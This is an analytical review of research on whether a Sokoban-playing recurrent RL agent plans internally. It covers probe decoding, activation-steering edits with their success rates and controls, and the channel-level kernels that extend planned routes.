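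If thinking steps had helped before any plan was readable, the readable plan could not have been the reason. But the correlation can't show that the plan causes the benefit, because all the copies come from a single training run. The agent was improving in many ways during that run, and any two abilities that grow over the same period will be correlated. The probes also predict the agent's behaviour, so a low score early in training may partly reflect erratic play. The count of extra levels, as the appendix describes it, leaves out levels that the agent loses when it gets more time.

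For a closer comparison, the group measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking. The ability to improve the plan also appeared early in training, and the copies that improved their plans more also gained more levels. This links the benefit to what happens during the thinking steps, and not just to how readable the plan is. However, general improvement during training could still produce both the larger plan improvements and the larger gains in levels.

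Taufeeque and colleagues followed their agent for much longer, through two billion training steps. They compared its success rate with eight thinking steps and with none, and found that most of the benefit of thinking appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, even though the agent's success rate on medium levels without thinking steps rose from 47.9% after 100 million training steps to 76.6% at the end.

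The researchers speculate that the network learned to judge when a medium-difficulty level needs more time. An agent that already takes extra time when it needs to has less to gain from being forced to wait. The benefit of forced waiting is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent plans, because it can shrink while the agent improves.

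## Does the agent follow an edited plan in levels designed for the test?

A probe can predict an agent's moves from information that the agent never uses. Suppose the network's activations contained a map of where its moves would lead, but the network chose those moves without using the map. The map would be accurate, and it would improve with thinking time as the choices settled, but erasing it would not change the agent's moves. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* acknowledges that decoding plans does not by itself confirm that they influence behaviour.

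The test is to edit the agent's plan without changing the board and see whether the agent follows the edited plan. Bush and colleagues ran it on levels they built by hand, so that each offered a clear choice and the agent's decision was easy to score.

### Adding an arrow

To make the network represent a square as belonging to class *k*, the group adds the 1×1 probe's weights for that class, $w_k$, to the numbers *g* that one layer's cell state holds at that square:

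$$g' = g + \alpha\, w_k$$

The constant α sets the strength of the edit, and the main experiments use α = 1. That value has no special meaning, because the length of $w_k$ depends on how the probe was trained.

The probe's own output at the edited square changes by simple algebra. The logit for any class *j* becomes

$$l'_j = w_j \cdot (g + \alpha w_k) = l_j + \alpha\,(w_j \cdot w_k)$$

The edit adds α times the squared length of $w_k$, which is always positive, to the probe's score for the chosen class. A large enough edit will therefore usually make the probe output the chosen arrow, whether or not the network uses that information. Evidence that the network uses it has to come from the unedited squares and the agent's moves.

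An edit made only once would also fade, because a gate scales the old cell state at every tick. If the gate multiplied an entry by 0.8 each time, about half of the edit would remain after the three ticks of a game step. The network also receives the true board at every tick, and that board still shows an open route where the edit is meant to rule one out. The group therefore repeats the edits throughout the episode.

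### Levels with a short route and a long one

In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region of the board, and the agent can reach that region by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short option in both kinds of level. The edits are meant to make it take the long one.

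The procedure has two parts, which the group calls the short-route and directional interventions:

1. At every step of the episode, add the NEVER vector at the squares of the short route.
2. At every step until the agent starts on the long route, add a direction vector at the beginning of that route.

In Agent-Shortcut levels, both parts use vectors from the agent-direction probe. The second part puts the direction on the first square of the long path and ends once the agent steps onto that square. In Box-Shortcut levels, both parts use vectors from the box-direction probe. The second part puts the direction on the box's starting square and ends once the agent has pushed the box off it.

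The edit specifies only a small part of the route. In a simple example, which is not one of the group's levels, a box is on B3 and a target is on D3, using the same coordinates as before, with open floor around them. The short route pushes the box right from B3 and C3. A longer one pushes it up from B3, right from B2, right from C2 and down from D2. The edit adds UP at B3 and NEVER at C3, but nothing at B2, C2 or D2, so the network has to fill in the other three pushes. The agent also has to find its own way to the correct side of the box for each push.

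The published examples suggest that the network does fill them in. The examples compare plans decoded from the final layer after four steps, with and without the edit. With the edit, the decoded plan follows the long route, including squares where the group added nothing. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

The group designed 25 Agent-Shortcut and 25 Box-Shortcut levels, then rotated and reflected each design to make eight versions, giving 200 levels of each kind. Across the eight versions of a design, the first move of the long route points in each of the four directions twice, so the results do not depend on one direction's vector working unusually well. But the eight versions are not independent tests. If the edit failed on all eight versions of one design, the success rate for that kind of level would fall by four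 percentage points.

An edit succeeds only if the agent solves the level by the long route. It fails if the agent sets off on the long path and then wanders until time runs out, or pushes the box the long way and gets it stuck. An edit that only confused the agent would therefore rarely succeed. But both routes lead to a solution, so the edit has to overcome only the agent's preference for the shorter one. The test does not show whether an edit could lead the agent into a move that makes the level unsolvable.

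### How often the edits worked

Bush and colleagues edited one layer at a time and repeated each experiment with five separately trained probes. As a baseline, they did the same with five randomly initialised probes, scaling the random vectors to about the same length as the trained ones. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation across the five probes.

| Level type and layer edited | Trained probes | Random probes |
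|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, layer 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) |
| Agent-Shortcut, layer 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) |
| Agent-Shortcut, layer 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box-Shortcut, layer 1 | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| Box-Shortcut, layer 2 | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| Box-Shortcut, layer 3 | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The trained vectors beat the random average everywhere. The agent edits worked at least nine times in ten in every layer. The box edits were less reliable but worked better in later layers.

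The box rates are probably lower partly because the agent must walk around a box to change its direction, and the edit doesn't include those steps. The success rates can't confirm this because they don't distinguish an agent that ignored the edit and took the short route from one that followed the edit but failed to finish.

The single-square box probe scored highest on layer 2, but the box edits succeeded more often on layer 3. The network computes its move from layer 3, so a change there affects the move most directly.

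The small spreads for the trained probes are a poor measure of how certain the results are. The five probes learned from the same data and ended with almost identical scores, so their vectors are probably almost identical too. The spread measures differences between training runs and leaves out the uncertainty from having only 25 designs. The figure of 98.8% with no spread also can't be exactly right for 200 levels. If all five probes had the same success rate, it would be a multiple of 0.5%, and a mixture of 98.5% and 99% that averages 98.8% would have a spread of at least 0.2 points. The error, wherever it lies, is too small to affect the conclusion.

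### Why do random vectors sometimes work?

Random vectors have no intended meaning, but they still sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the Agent-Shortcut levels. The standard deviations suggest that results varied widely between probes. In the third layer, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of them succeeded in about 69% of levels or more. The same arithmetic gives at least one probe at 59% or higher in the first layer and at least one at 66% or higher in the second. So in every layer, at least one random probe steered the agent in most of the levels, and most of the others must have done much worse.

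The design of the levels probably explains why random vectors sometimes work. Each level has only two routes, so anything that reliably closes the short one will send a competent agent down the long one. The edit adds the same random vector at every square of the short route, at every step. In 32 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.18 in size and is as likely to be positive as negative. Some random vectors will therefore point partly in the direction that marks a square as unusable, and adding them repeatedly can make up for a poor match. Others will point partly the opposite way. A vector of the first kind would work in many levels and one of the second kind in hardly any, which fits the large spreads.

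Later work on the other group's network makes this more plausible. Taufeeque and colleagues found that negative values at obstacles prune a route and let another emerge. A random vector that happened to produce such values could have the same effect as an obstacle. Nobody has tested whether this happens in Bush's agent.

The random results weaken the comparison, especially for the agent's path. Because the five trained probes are nearly identical, the experiment in each layer effectively compares one trained set of vectors with five random sets. If about one random set in five works on most levels, a single success could be luck. But the probes for the three layers are trained separately, and all three reach success rates of 90% or more. Luck would have to produce all three results, each with a higher success rate than the random probes usually reached.

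The clearest result comes from box edits on layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded in 80.6% of levels on average. The five random probes averaged 4.1% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so none of them can have succeeded in more than about 15% of levels. For box edits on the first two layers, the published figures don't rule out that the best random probe did as well as the trained ones.

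A sharper control would use a trained vector with the wrong meaning. For example, the group could add LEFT at the start of a long route that begins with a move up. Unlike most random vectors, LEFT lies in a direction that the network uses, so this would test whether the agent responds to the arrow's meaning or merely to a disturbance. Another control would put the NEVER vector on squares away from both routes. If the agent still switched to the long route, the vector could not be working by closing the short one.

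### Stronger edits, more arrows, and no NEVER

Bush and colleagues varied the edit strength α and added direction vectors to between zero and three squares on the long route. Very weak edits did little, and very strong ones reduced the success rate. They suggest that weak edits barely change what the network represents, while strong ones push its activations outside their range during training, where the network's computations may no longer work properly.

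Extra arrows helped when α was low and hurt when it was high. Several weak edits in a row can reinforce one another, but each additional strong edit takes the network further from its normal activity. The best α therefore depends on the number of arrows, so a failed edit at one strength doesn't show that a representation has no influence.

Bush and colleagues also tried the edits without the NEVER vector, using only the direction vectors. The edits became less successful in both kinds of level, but the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. In their conference slides, they describe the direction vectors as encouraging the agent to step onto certain squares and the NEVER vector as making it avoid others. The larger drop suggests that avoiding squares matters more when the agent is choosing its own path.

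Because of this difference, the group hypothesises that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, and box routes more by extending the arrows already there.

The rules of the experiment could produce the same difference with a single mechanism, because a push is harder to undo than a step. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the direction edit stops as soon as the agent steps onto the first square of the long path. If the short route carries no NEVER vectors, the agent can then turn around, and the short route may still be quicker. In a Box-Shortcut level, the edit stops after the first push. To return to the short route, the agent would have to walk around the box and push it back, if the walls allow this. To separate the two explanations, the group could keep the direction edit on for longer, or use levels in which the first step onto the long path cannot be undone.

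Because NEVER is important, the high agent rates are good evidence that the network uses a signal that closes squares to the agent, but much weaker evidence that it follows the individual direction arrows on the agent's path. The evidence that the network uses the arrows is better for boxes, because the box direction vectors keep more of their effect on their own. Taufeeque and colleagues edited their own agent with a different method, based on projection, and also concluded that the plan representation is causal, but the two groups' results conflict on edits to the agent's direction.

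Bush and colleagues also published five examples in which they blocked a route by changing the board itself. After the first step, they added a wall across the route that the decoded plan had chosen for a box. Over the next few steps, the decoded plan changed to a different route around the wall. These examples show that the decoded plan responds to a blocked route. The edits in the NEVER experiment show that the agent's behaviour also responds when only the activations mark the route as blocked.

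### Helping the agent solve levels that it fails

Random disturbance can sometimes make an agent take a detour, so causing one is a modest achievement. Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better than it does by default, and built 200 Cutoff levels to test this, again from 25 designs in eight orientations.

These levels closely resemble the corridor levels used to study thinking time, in which the agent blocks its own way to the far box if it pushes the near box onto the target at the entrance. In these levels, the agent starts one square away from the near box instead of right beside it.

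Without thinking steps, the agent solves none of the 200 levels. With enough of them, it solves the vast majority. The agent can therefore work out the solution, but acts before it has done so. The edits try to supply the missing result of that computation. The group tested three versions:

- Agent-Only adds an agent-direction vector at the corridor entrance, pointing into the corridor.
- Box-Only adds a box-direction vector at the near box's starting square, pointing out of the way of the entrance.
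- Agent-and-Box does both.

The group repeats the edit at every tick until the agent moves the near box. It counts an edit as successful if the agent solves the level. These edits don't use a NEVER vector, so they can't work just by closing a route.

The Box-Only edit specifies the correct first push. The Agent-Only edit specifies only that the agent will walk through the entrance, so the agent still has to register that a box on the entrance square would block its way, and then find another place for the box. During thinking steps, the decoded plan reaches roughly the same stage as this edit once the route has grown back from the far end of the corridor to the entrance.

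Each version made the agent solve levels that it fails on its own, at least when applied to a suitable layer. The edit stops at the first push, so the agent must enter the corridor, deal with the far box and come back for the near one without further help. The edits therefore do more than steer the agent along a marked path.

A delay could produce some of the same successes. The unaided agent fails because it moves too soon, so any disturbance that made it hesitate or walk about for a few steps would give it the thinking time it needs. The random probes are a partial check because they disturb the network without suggesting a particular move. The group reports that trained vectors clearly did better than random ones in some combinations of layer and edit. Counting the steps before the first push would be a more direct check. If the agent pushes the near box aside as promptly as it would otherwise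 have pushed it onto the target, the success is due to the added arrow rather than extra time.

### Which layer notices the conflict?

In the Cutoff levels, the success of Agent-Only and Box-Only edits depended on which layer was edited. On layer 2, Agent-Only edits were highly successful, while Box-Only edits did no better than random vectors. On layer 3, Box-Only edits were much more successful than Agent-Only edits.

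Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. If so, when an edit at layer 2 adds entering the corridor to the agent's plan, later computation would detect that the box must not go onto the entrance square and would reroute the box. An edit to the agent's arrow at layer 3 would come too late for this check. An edit to the box's arrow would still work there, because the network would update its box routes in that layer.

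That account fits the pattern, but the network's layers form a loop. Layer 3's output feeds into layer 1 on the next tick, and layer 1's output then feeds into layer 2. The group repeated the edits at every tick, so an agent arrow added to layer 3 had a path back to layer 2 before the next move. If layer 2 could use that arrow, Agent-Only edits on layer 3 should also have worked. They might have failed because the signal weakens on the way, or because layer 2 doesn't use agent arrows that arrive by this route. The success rates are consistent with either explanation.

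The good results for Box-Only edits on layer 3 have a simpler explanation. The network computes its move from layer 3, so a new box arrow there may change the next move directly without revising the wider plan. The poor results on layer 2 may also have a cause other than conflict detection. The network can use box arrows on that layer, since box edits there succeeded in 72.7% of Box-Shortcut levels. But in Cutoff levels, unlike Box-Shortcut levels, the box is next to a target. The network may have a strong tendency to push a box onto an adjacent target, and later computation could restore the plan to do so after an edit on layer 2.

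A researcher could test the group's suggestion more directly by making an Agent-Only edit on layer 2 and using the probes to decode the near box's arrow in every layer at every tick. If the suggestion is right, the arrow should turn away from the entrance in layer 3 first, and in layers 1 and 2 only on the next tick. Blocking the connection from layer 2 to layer 3 during the edit should then stop the arrow from changing in the same tick.

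## Does editing the plan still work on hard levels?

In Bush's shortcut levels, both of the agent's routes led to a solution, and an edit only had to change which one the agent took. Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits during ordinary play on the hard Boxoban levels, where many of the agent's alternatives are bad. Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect about half the time. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the agent edits in the shortcut levels.

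### The smallest change that reaches a chosen logit

Bush's edit adds a fixed vector, so it raises the probe's logit by the same amount wherever it is applied. Taufeeque's group instead chooses the logit it wants and calculates the change needed to reach it. Let *h* be the list of 192 numbers at one square, covering the hidden and cell states of all three layers, and let *p* be the probe's weights for one class. The logit is *h* · *p*. The group looks for the new list *h′* that is closest to *h* and has a logit of at least α:

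$$\min_{h'} \|h' - h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h' \cdot p \ge \alpha$$

Here α is a target for the logit, whereas in Bush's edit it was a multiplier.

Any change to *h* has a part along *p* and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the change larger without affecting the logit, so the smallest change lies entirely along *p* and has the form *h′* = *h* + λ*p*. The new logit is then *h* · *p* + λ‖*p*‖². Setting this equal to α gives λ = (α − *h* · *p*)/‖*p*‖². If the logit is already above α, no change is needed, so the full formula is

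$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\|p\|^2}$$

Suppose the logit for UP is 4, ‖*p*‖² is 2 and α is 30. The logit has to rise by 26 to reach α, and each copy of *p* raises it by 2, so *h′* = *h* + 13*p*. Adding *p* once would raise the logit only to 6.

Bush's method could also add 13*p* with its multiplier set to 13, but it would add that same vector at every square, raising a logit of −8 to 18 and one of 20 to 46. Taufeeque's formula brings both to 30. If the network retains part of an earlier edit, repeating Bush's method adds the full vector again and the total grows, while repeating Taufeeque's formula replaces only what has faded.

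The group also sets the logits of the other four classes to zero. In the example, suppose the logit for NEVER was 10 and adding *p* didn't change it. After one addition, UP would be at 6, so the probe would still output NEVER. With UP at 30 and the others at 0, the probe outputs UP with near certainty.

The formula above handles one logit at a time, and the group doesn't explain how it combines the five. Changing them one after another could disturb those already set, unless the weight lists are at right angles to each other. A single calculation avoids this. If the five lists are the rows of a matrix *W*, and *t* is the list of desired logits (30, 0, 0, 0, 0), the smallest change that reaches all five is

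$$h' = h + W^{\top}(W W^{\top})^{-1}(t - W h)$$

provided that no row is a combination of the others.

With the other four logits at zero, a logit of 5 already gives a probability of 97%. The target of 30 is much higher because the edit also has to affect the network. The group tried a range of targets for each probe and kept the one that worked best. Low targets could fail to change the agent's behaviour, while high ones could make it act randomly.

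The formula finds the smallest change, but doesn't keep the result within the network's normal range. Every number in the hidden state is a product of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range in normal play, but an edit with a high target can push it outside.

### What the edits did on hard levels

The group tested four probes: box-direction, agent-direction, next-box and next-target. The next-box probe marks the square of the box that the agent will move next, and the next-target probe marks the target on which it will next put a box. Each edit changed the activations only at the current square of the relevant box, target or agent. The group measured the causal effect as the share of edits after which the agent acted as the edit specified. The average comes from 24,000 data points and the best case from 8,000.

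| Probe | F1 when predicting | Target logit α | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 30 | 49.3% (± 2.0) | 82.5% (± 2.5) |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 10 | 7.1% (± 0.3) | 20.7% (± 0.7) |
| Next box | 74.2% | 40 | 5.5% (± 1.0) | 15.1% (± 2.5) |
| Next target | 54.3% | 30 | 4.6% (± 0.8) | 13.2% (± 2.0) |

The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, yet its edits almost never work. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether editing along its direction will change behaviour. The network might still use information about the next box but store it in a form that this edit doesn't change.

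The results have no random vectors for comparison, but the box average is high enough to show that those edits did more than disturb the network. The best case tries three alternative directions in each situation, and 24,000 is three times 8,000, so the average probably covers the same three edits individually. If the edits only disturbed the network, the agent would respond the same way whichever direction the group chose. Its response could then match at most one of the three directions, and the average couldn't exceed 33.3%. The box edits averaged 49.3%, so the chosen direction must have mattered. The agent edits averaged well below 33.3%, so this argument can't show whether their direction mattered.

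The margins of error suggest that the 24,000 data points behind the box result are not independent. If they were, the margin would be about 0.6 points. The reported margin of 2.0 points is what about 2,400 independent trials would give. This may be because a box's next push stays the same over many steps of an episode. The result is still precise enough to compare with 33.3%.

### Is the best-case measure fair?

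Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box edits seemed to work only when the new push didn't lead to what they call a naive deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave the wall to reach its target. The best-case measure therefore tries all three alternative directions for a box and counts a success if at least one works without causing a naive deadlock.

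Some correction to the average is reasonable because it may include edits that no agent could follow. A box with a wall on one side can move only along the wall. If the agent was going to push it left, the only possible alternative is right, and the other two edits must fail whatever the network represents. There were exactly three edits per situation, which suggests that the average includes such cases. Other edits specify a push that is possible but would ruin the level. If the agent doesn't make that push, its plan may still be guiding it, while another part of the network blocks the bad move.

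But the best-case measure also gives each situation three chances to succeed, which would raise the score even if deadlocks caused none of the failures. If the three tries were independent and each succeeded at the average rate *q*, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *q*)³. The table compares this with the reported figures.

| Probe | Average effect | Expected from three independent tries | Reported best case |
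|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 19.8% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Three tries are enough to explain nearly all of the rise from 49.3% to 82.5%. The rise is therefore not evidence that deadlocks caused the failed box edits, although deadlocks may have caused many of them.

Edits that only disturb the agent are also more likely to count as successes under the best-case score. If every edit made the agent push the box in its second-choice direction, one of the three tries would always match, and the score could reach 100% even though the agent ignored the direction in the edit.

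This makes the best-case measure too lenient as a test of whether the agent follows the edited arrow. A fairer correction would remove impossible pushes and naive deadlocks by a fixed rule before the test, then report the success rate of the remaining edits. If the removed edits had mostly failed, the box score would rise above 49.3%, but nobody has published the corrected figure.

The average is also closer to the group's definition of a causally represented plan, which requires later actions to change as the probe predicts. When the agent does not make a ruinous push, its action disagrees with the probe's output, even if avoiding the push is sensible. An arrow at a box's square strongly influences the next push, but the network can override it.

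### An edit that settles a choice, and one that wears off

The group also tried edits in small levels of its own. In one, a single box is next to a target, and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right. Without an edit, the agent takes three steps to the right, returns to its starting point and then goes left, wasting six moves. The group used the agent-direction probe to add arrows for the right-hand path on the first step, and the agent followed that path. With arrows for the left-hand path instead, the agent went left without the detour.

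This shows that agent-direction edits can work in Taufeeque's network. But it is an easy case, because neither path is better and a small push can determine which one the agent takes. Later work on the network found that competing directions suppress each other at a square, which would help a small advantage grow.

The other level is nearly empty, so a box has many possible routes. The group used box-direction edits to impose a roundabout route during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When the edits stopped at the fifth step, the agent switched to a simpler route. The group reports that the agent usually abandons an imposed poor plan once the edits stop.

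Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from these levels that the agent prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. The results on hard levels support this, but the small levels alone are weak evidence because the two described here differ in more than the probe used. One gives the agent a choice between equal paths, while the other imposes a poor route on a box.

### What the unedited squares still contain

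The group suggests that both the refused deadlocks and the return to better plans may happen because only one square was edited. The activations at other squares would still contain the old plan, and the contradiction could make the network malfunction.

In one example, a box is on B3, a target is on D3, and the agent plans to push the box right twice. An edit changes the arrow on B3 to UP. The arrow on C3 still points right, towards the target, and A3 still has an agent arrow leading to the left side of the box, where the agent must stand to push it right. Nothing outside B3 supports an upward push. The network also builds routes by extending arrows from one square to the next, so the unchanged arrow on C3 can help restore the original arrow on B3.

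This explanation fits the failed edits, but "malfunction" is an odd word for what happened on the near-empty level, where the agent ended up with a better route than the imposed one. The network receives the true board at every tick, so it may have built a new plan from the board once the edit stopped. That could happen even if the edit had left no contradictions.

To distinguish these two possibilities, the group could replace the entire plan with a consistent but longer one, including the arrows for both the box and the agent, and then stop editing. If leftover arrows were the problem, the agent should follow the new plan to the end. If the network keeps rebuilding its plan from the board, the agent should sometimes return to the shorter route.

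### Why did agent edits work in one study and fail in the other?

The two studies also disagree about which kind of edit works better. Agent edits worked better than box edits in Bush's shortcut levels, and much worse in Taufeeque's hard ones. The studies differ in many ways:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Built by hand, with a short and a long path that both work | Hard Boxoban levels |
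| Squares edited | All of the short path, and the first square of the long path | The agent's current square |
| Repetition | Throughout the episode for the short path, and until the agent enters the long path for the arrow | Tested at individual steps |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long path | The agent acts as the edit specifies |
| Change | Adds the probe's vector | Raises one logit to 10 and sets the others to 0 |
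| Activations | Cell state of one layer | Hidden and cell states of all three layers |
| Meaning of the arrow | How the agent enters the square | How the agent leaves the square |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Some of these differences should have favoured Taufeeque's edits, which changed more of the network's state and adjusted their strength to each square. The group says its method is needed to see causal effects on hard levels, but it gives no success rates for simple addition on those levels.

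The choice of activations doesn't explain the gap either. In later work on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the first tick of every step, and performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels. Bush's edits still worked far more often, even though they changed only the cell state, which seems to be the less important of the two, at least in Taufeeque's network.

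Bush's success rule wasn't obviously easier to meet. Bush's agent had to complete a whole level by the long path, while Taufeeque's group checked only whether the agent took the specified action. But Bush's levels left just two sensible options, and the edit ruled out one of them. On a hard level, an edit may direct the agent into a wall or away from everything it needs to do.

Walls can explain only part of the low score. Once the agent has moved, it can nearly always step back to the square it came from, so at least one alternative move is usually possible. But the agent edits failed in about four situations out of five, even with three tries. In most of these situations, an edit must have specified a move that was possible, and the agent didn't make it.

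#### Walking and pushing

A better explanation is that the agent's own arrows matter mainly when it is walking between pushes. When Taufeeque and colleagues later edited individual channels, their agent edits worked 53.2% of the time. They attributed the failures to steps on which the agent was pushing a box, which they hadn't filtered out. During a push, the box's arrow already determines where the agent must go. In Bush's Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent instead chooses between two walking paths to the boxes.

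This could account for only some of the gap. Suppose half of the agent's moves were pushes, and agent edits never worked on them. An average of 7.1% over all moves would then mean 14.2% on walking moves, and the best case would rise from 20.7% to 41.4%, both still far below 90%.

#### One arrow or a closed path

Bush's agent edits relied heavily on marking the whole short path as NEVER. Taufeeque's edit put a single arrow on the agent's current square and left the rest of the planned path open, which may be why the edit rarely worked.

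The level with two equal paths supports this explanation. The agent followed the edit there, even though the network and probe were the same ones that did badly on hard levels. The agent was choosing between walking paths, as in Bush's levels, and the group added arrows along the chosen path instead of at one square. If this result held over many levels, neither the longer training nor the choice of activations would be needed to explain the gap. One level isn't enough to show that, especially when its two paths are equally good.

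#### The probe and the agent

The probe may be part of the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues later concluded that their probes gave weight both to the channels that carry the plan and to channels that merely correlate with it. An edit along the probe's direction changes both, so some of the change is wasted or harmful. Directly editing the channels that carry the plan raised the agent score from 20.7% to 53.2%, but the box score only from 82.5% to 86.3%. The comparison is rough because the channel edits used a different set of 10,000 moves.

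The same work found that the pattern in a network channel can sit a few squares away from the part of the level it represents. A probe that reads one position may therefore learn from a nearby square's arrow, since neighbouring arrows on a route tend to agree. This helps the probe predict, but an edit at that position would change the nearby arrow instead of the intended one. Nobody has measured how much this reduced the success of the agent edits.

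The agents may also differ in how readily they take a detour. The penalty for ten extra steps is 0.1 for Bush's agent and 1.0 for Taufeeque's agent, as much as the reward for placing a box. Taufeeque's agent therefore had a larger incentive to avoid detours, and it trained for eight times as long, which gave it more practice at avoiding them. This would make the agent harder to steer onto a longer path, but the published experiments can't separate this effect from those of the other differences.

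The results are compatible. A sustained edit that closes one walking path can send the agent down another, while a single arrow under the agent rarely overrides the rest of its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their test as more rigorous because it uses thousands of positions from standard levels. It better measures how often a local edit works in ordinary play, but it can't measure how well a sustained edit would work there.

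#### An experiment to separate the explanations

The group could test the main explanations with its own agent on hard levels. A shortest-path program could find moments when the agent is walking to its next push and could get there by another path at most a few steps longer. At each moment, the group would restart from the same state and compare two edits. The first would put an arrow on the agent's current square for a single step. The second would mark the planned path NEVER and add an arrow at the start of the other path until the agent took it. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how often a disturbance alone has the same effect.

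If the single arrow worked well at these moments, the low score on hard levels would come mainly from testing it during pushes or where the agent had no good alternative. If only the longer edit worked, the number of squares and the repetition would matter more. If both failed, the problem would probably be in the probe or the agent. The group could then run Bush's shortcut levels on Taufeeque's agent, adding the outer wall its boards require, and compare edits made with the probe to edits made directly on the channels. If only the channel edits worked, that would suggest a problem with the probe, whereas if neither worked, it would suggest a difference between the agents.

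## How do the network's weights build the plan, and is that search?

A box-direction probe combines 192 numbers into a score, so it can show that a square holds information about a future push, but not which numbers the network uses. In work published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for those numbers in their own DRC(3,3). They found that single channels of the hidden state already map future moves, and that the filters connecting these channels extend routes across the board.

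### Reading moves from single channels

The hidden state has 32 channels in each of three layers. The group inspected all 96 by hand and sorted them by what their activity tracked.

| Group | Channels | What strong activity at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave the square in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave the square in one particular direction |
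| Combined path | 29 | A future move in any of two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on every square |
| Entity | 8 | A target, or in some channels a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The group counts 59 path channels, made up of the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels. Some of them mark a planned move with a negative value, and many have maps that are shifted by a square or two. To find each channel's shift, the group tried 25 possibilities and kept the one at which a linear regression best predicted the channel's activity from five features of the current board and twelve features of future moves.

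For the box-movement channels, the regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activity, compared with 0.21 when it used only the current board. The correlation for the unlabeled channels also rose, from 0.16 to 0.40, not far below the 0.48 for the combined path channels. Some unlabeled channels probably carry information about future moves too, so they aren't clearly distinct from the path channels.

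Single channels in neural networks often have no clear meaning, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on this network for their 2024 paper, using the 32 hidden-state numbers at each square. Every interpretable feature they found already had its own channel. For features that mark the agent's next move, the autoencoders scored on average 5.9 F1 points below single channels, with gaps from about one point for "down" to almost nine for "left". For features that mark targets and boxes, the scores differed by about two points at most.

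The channels in the next-move comparison were the pooled next-action channels, so the 5.9-point gap doesn't measure how well autoencoders recover the longer-term plan.

### Erasing what the channels remember

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous values of chosen channels to zero and recomputed their activity from a single observation. These channels kept what the network could compute from that observation but lost anything it had built up over several moves. The table shows how much this lowered the solve rate on medium levels.

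| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% (± 2.8) |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% (± 2.4) |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% (± 1.9) |

Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels. This is good evidence that path channels hold most of what the network carries from move to move. It doesn't show that the other 37 channels matter less within a move. These include the next-action channels, for example, which the network recomputes at every step.

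The group also edited the channels to change the agent's next move. Edits succeeded 99.7% of the time in the pooled next-action channels, 98.9% in the grid next-action channels, and 88.1% in the box-movement and agent-movement channels together. As with the earlier probe edits, the group counted a success if any alternative move worked. The scores near 100% confirm that the group labelled the next-action channels correctly, but they are not evidence of planning, because the network's output layers read the next move almost directly from those channels.

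### Extending a route by one square

A route starts with the encoder. Its two layers are linear, so the group could combine them with the 3×3 filter that follows into a single 9×9 filter for each channel and gate. In the first layer's box-movement channels, these filters respond to nearby boxes and targets. For example, the channel for downward pushes activates just below a box and just above a target. The first-layer channel the group shows for rightward pushes is an exception, because its filter starts routes only at the box and the agent.

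The 3×3 convolution filters between path channels, which the group calls plan extension kernels, then extend these beginnings. Linear kernels continue a route in the same direction, and turn kernels pass activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. Both kinds work forward from boxes and backward from targets.

Take a board with columns A to D, rows 1 to 3 and no inner walls. A box is on B2 and the target is D3. One route for the box is right from B2, right from C2 and down from D2. Suppose the encoder has put a value of 1 in the box-right channel at B2, where the box stands, and a value of 1 in the box-down channel at D2, just above the target. C2 is still empty in every channel. With invented weights of 0.6 for continuing straight and 0.3 for turning, one update adds these values at C2:

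| Channel | From RIGHT at B2 | From DOWN at D2 | Total at C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Box down | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Box up | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A push right from B2 would bring the box to C2, so the forward kernel copies activity one square to the right. From C2 the box could continue right or turn up or down, which explains the first column of numbers. The planned push down from D2 needs a box on D2, which a push right from C2 would provide. The backward turn kernel therefore moves activity one square to the left and from the box-down channel into the box-right channel. RIGHT receives activity from both ends of the route, so it scores much higher than the other directions.

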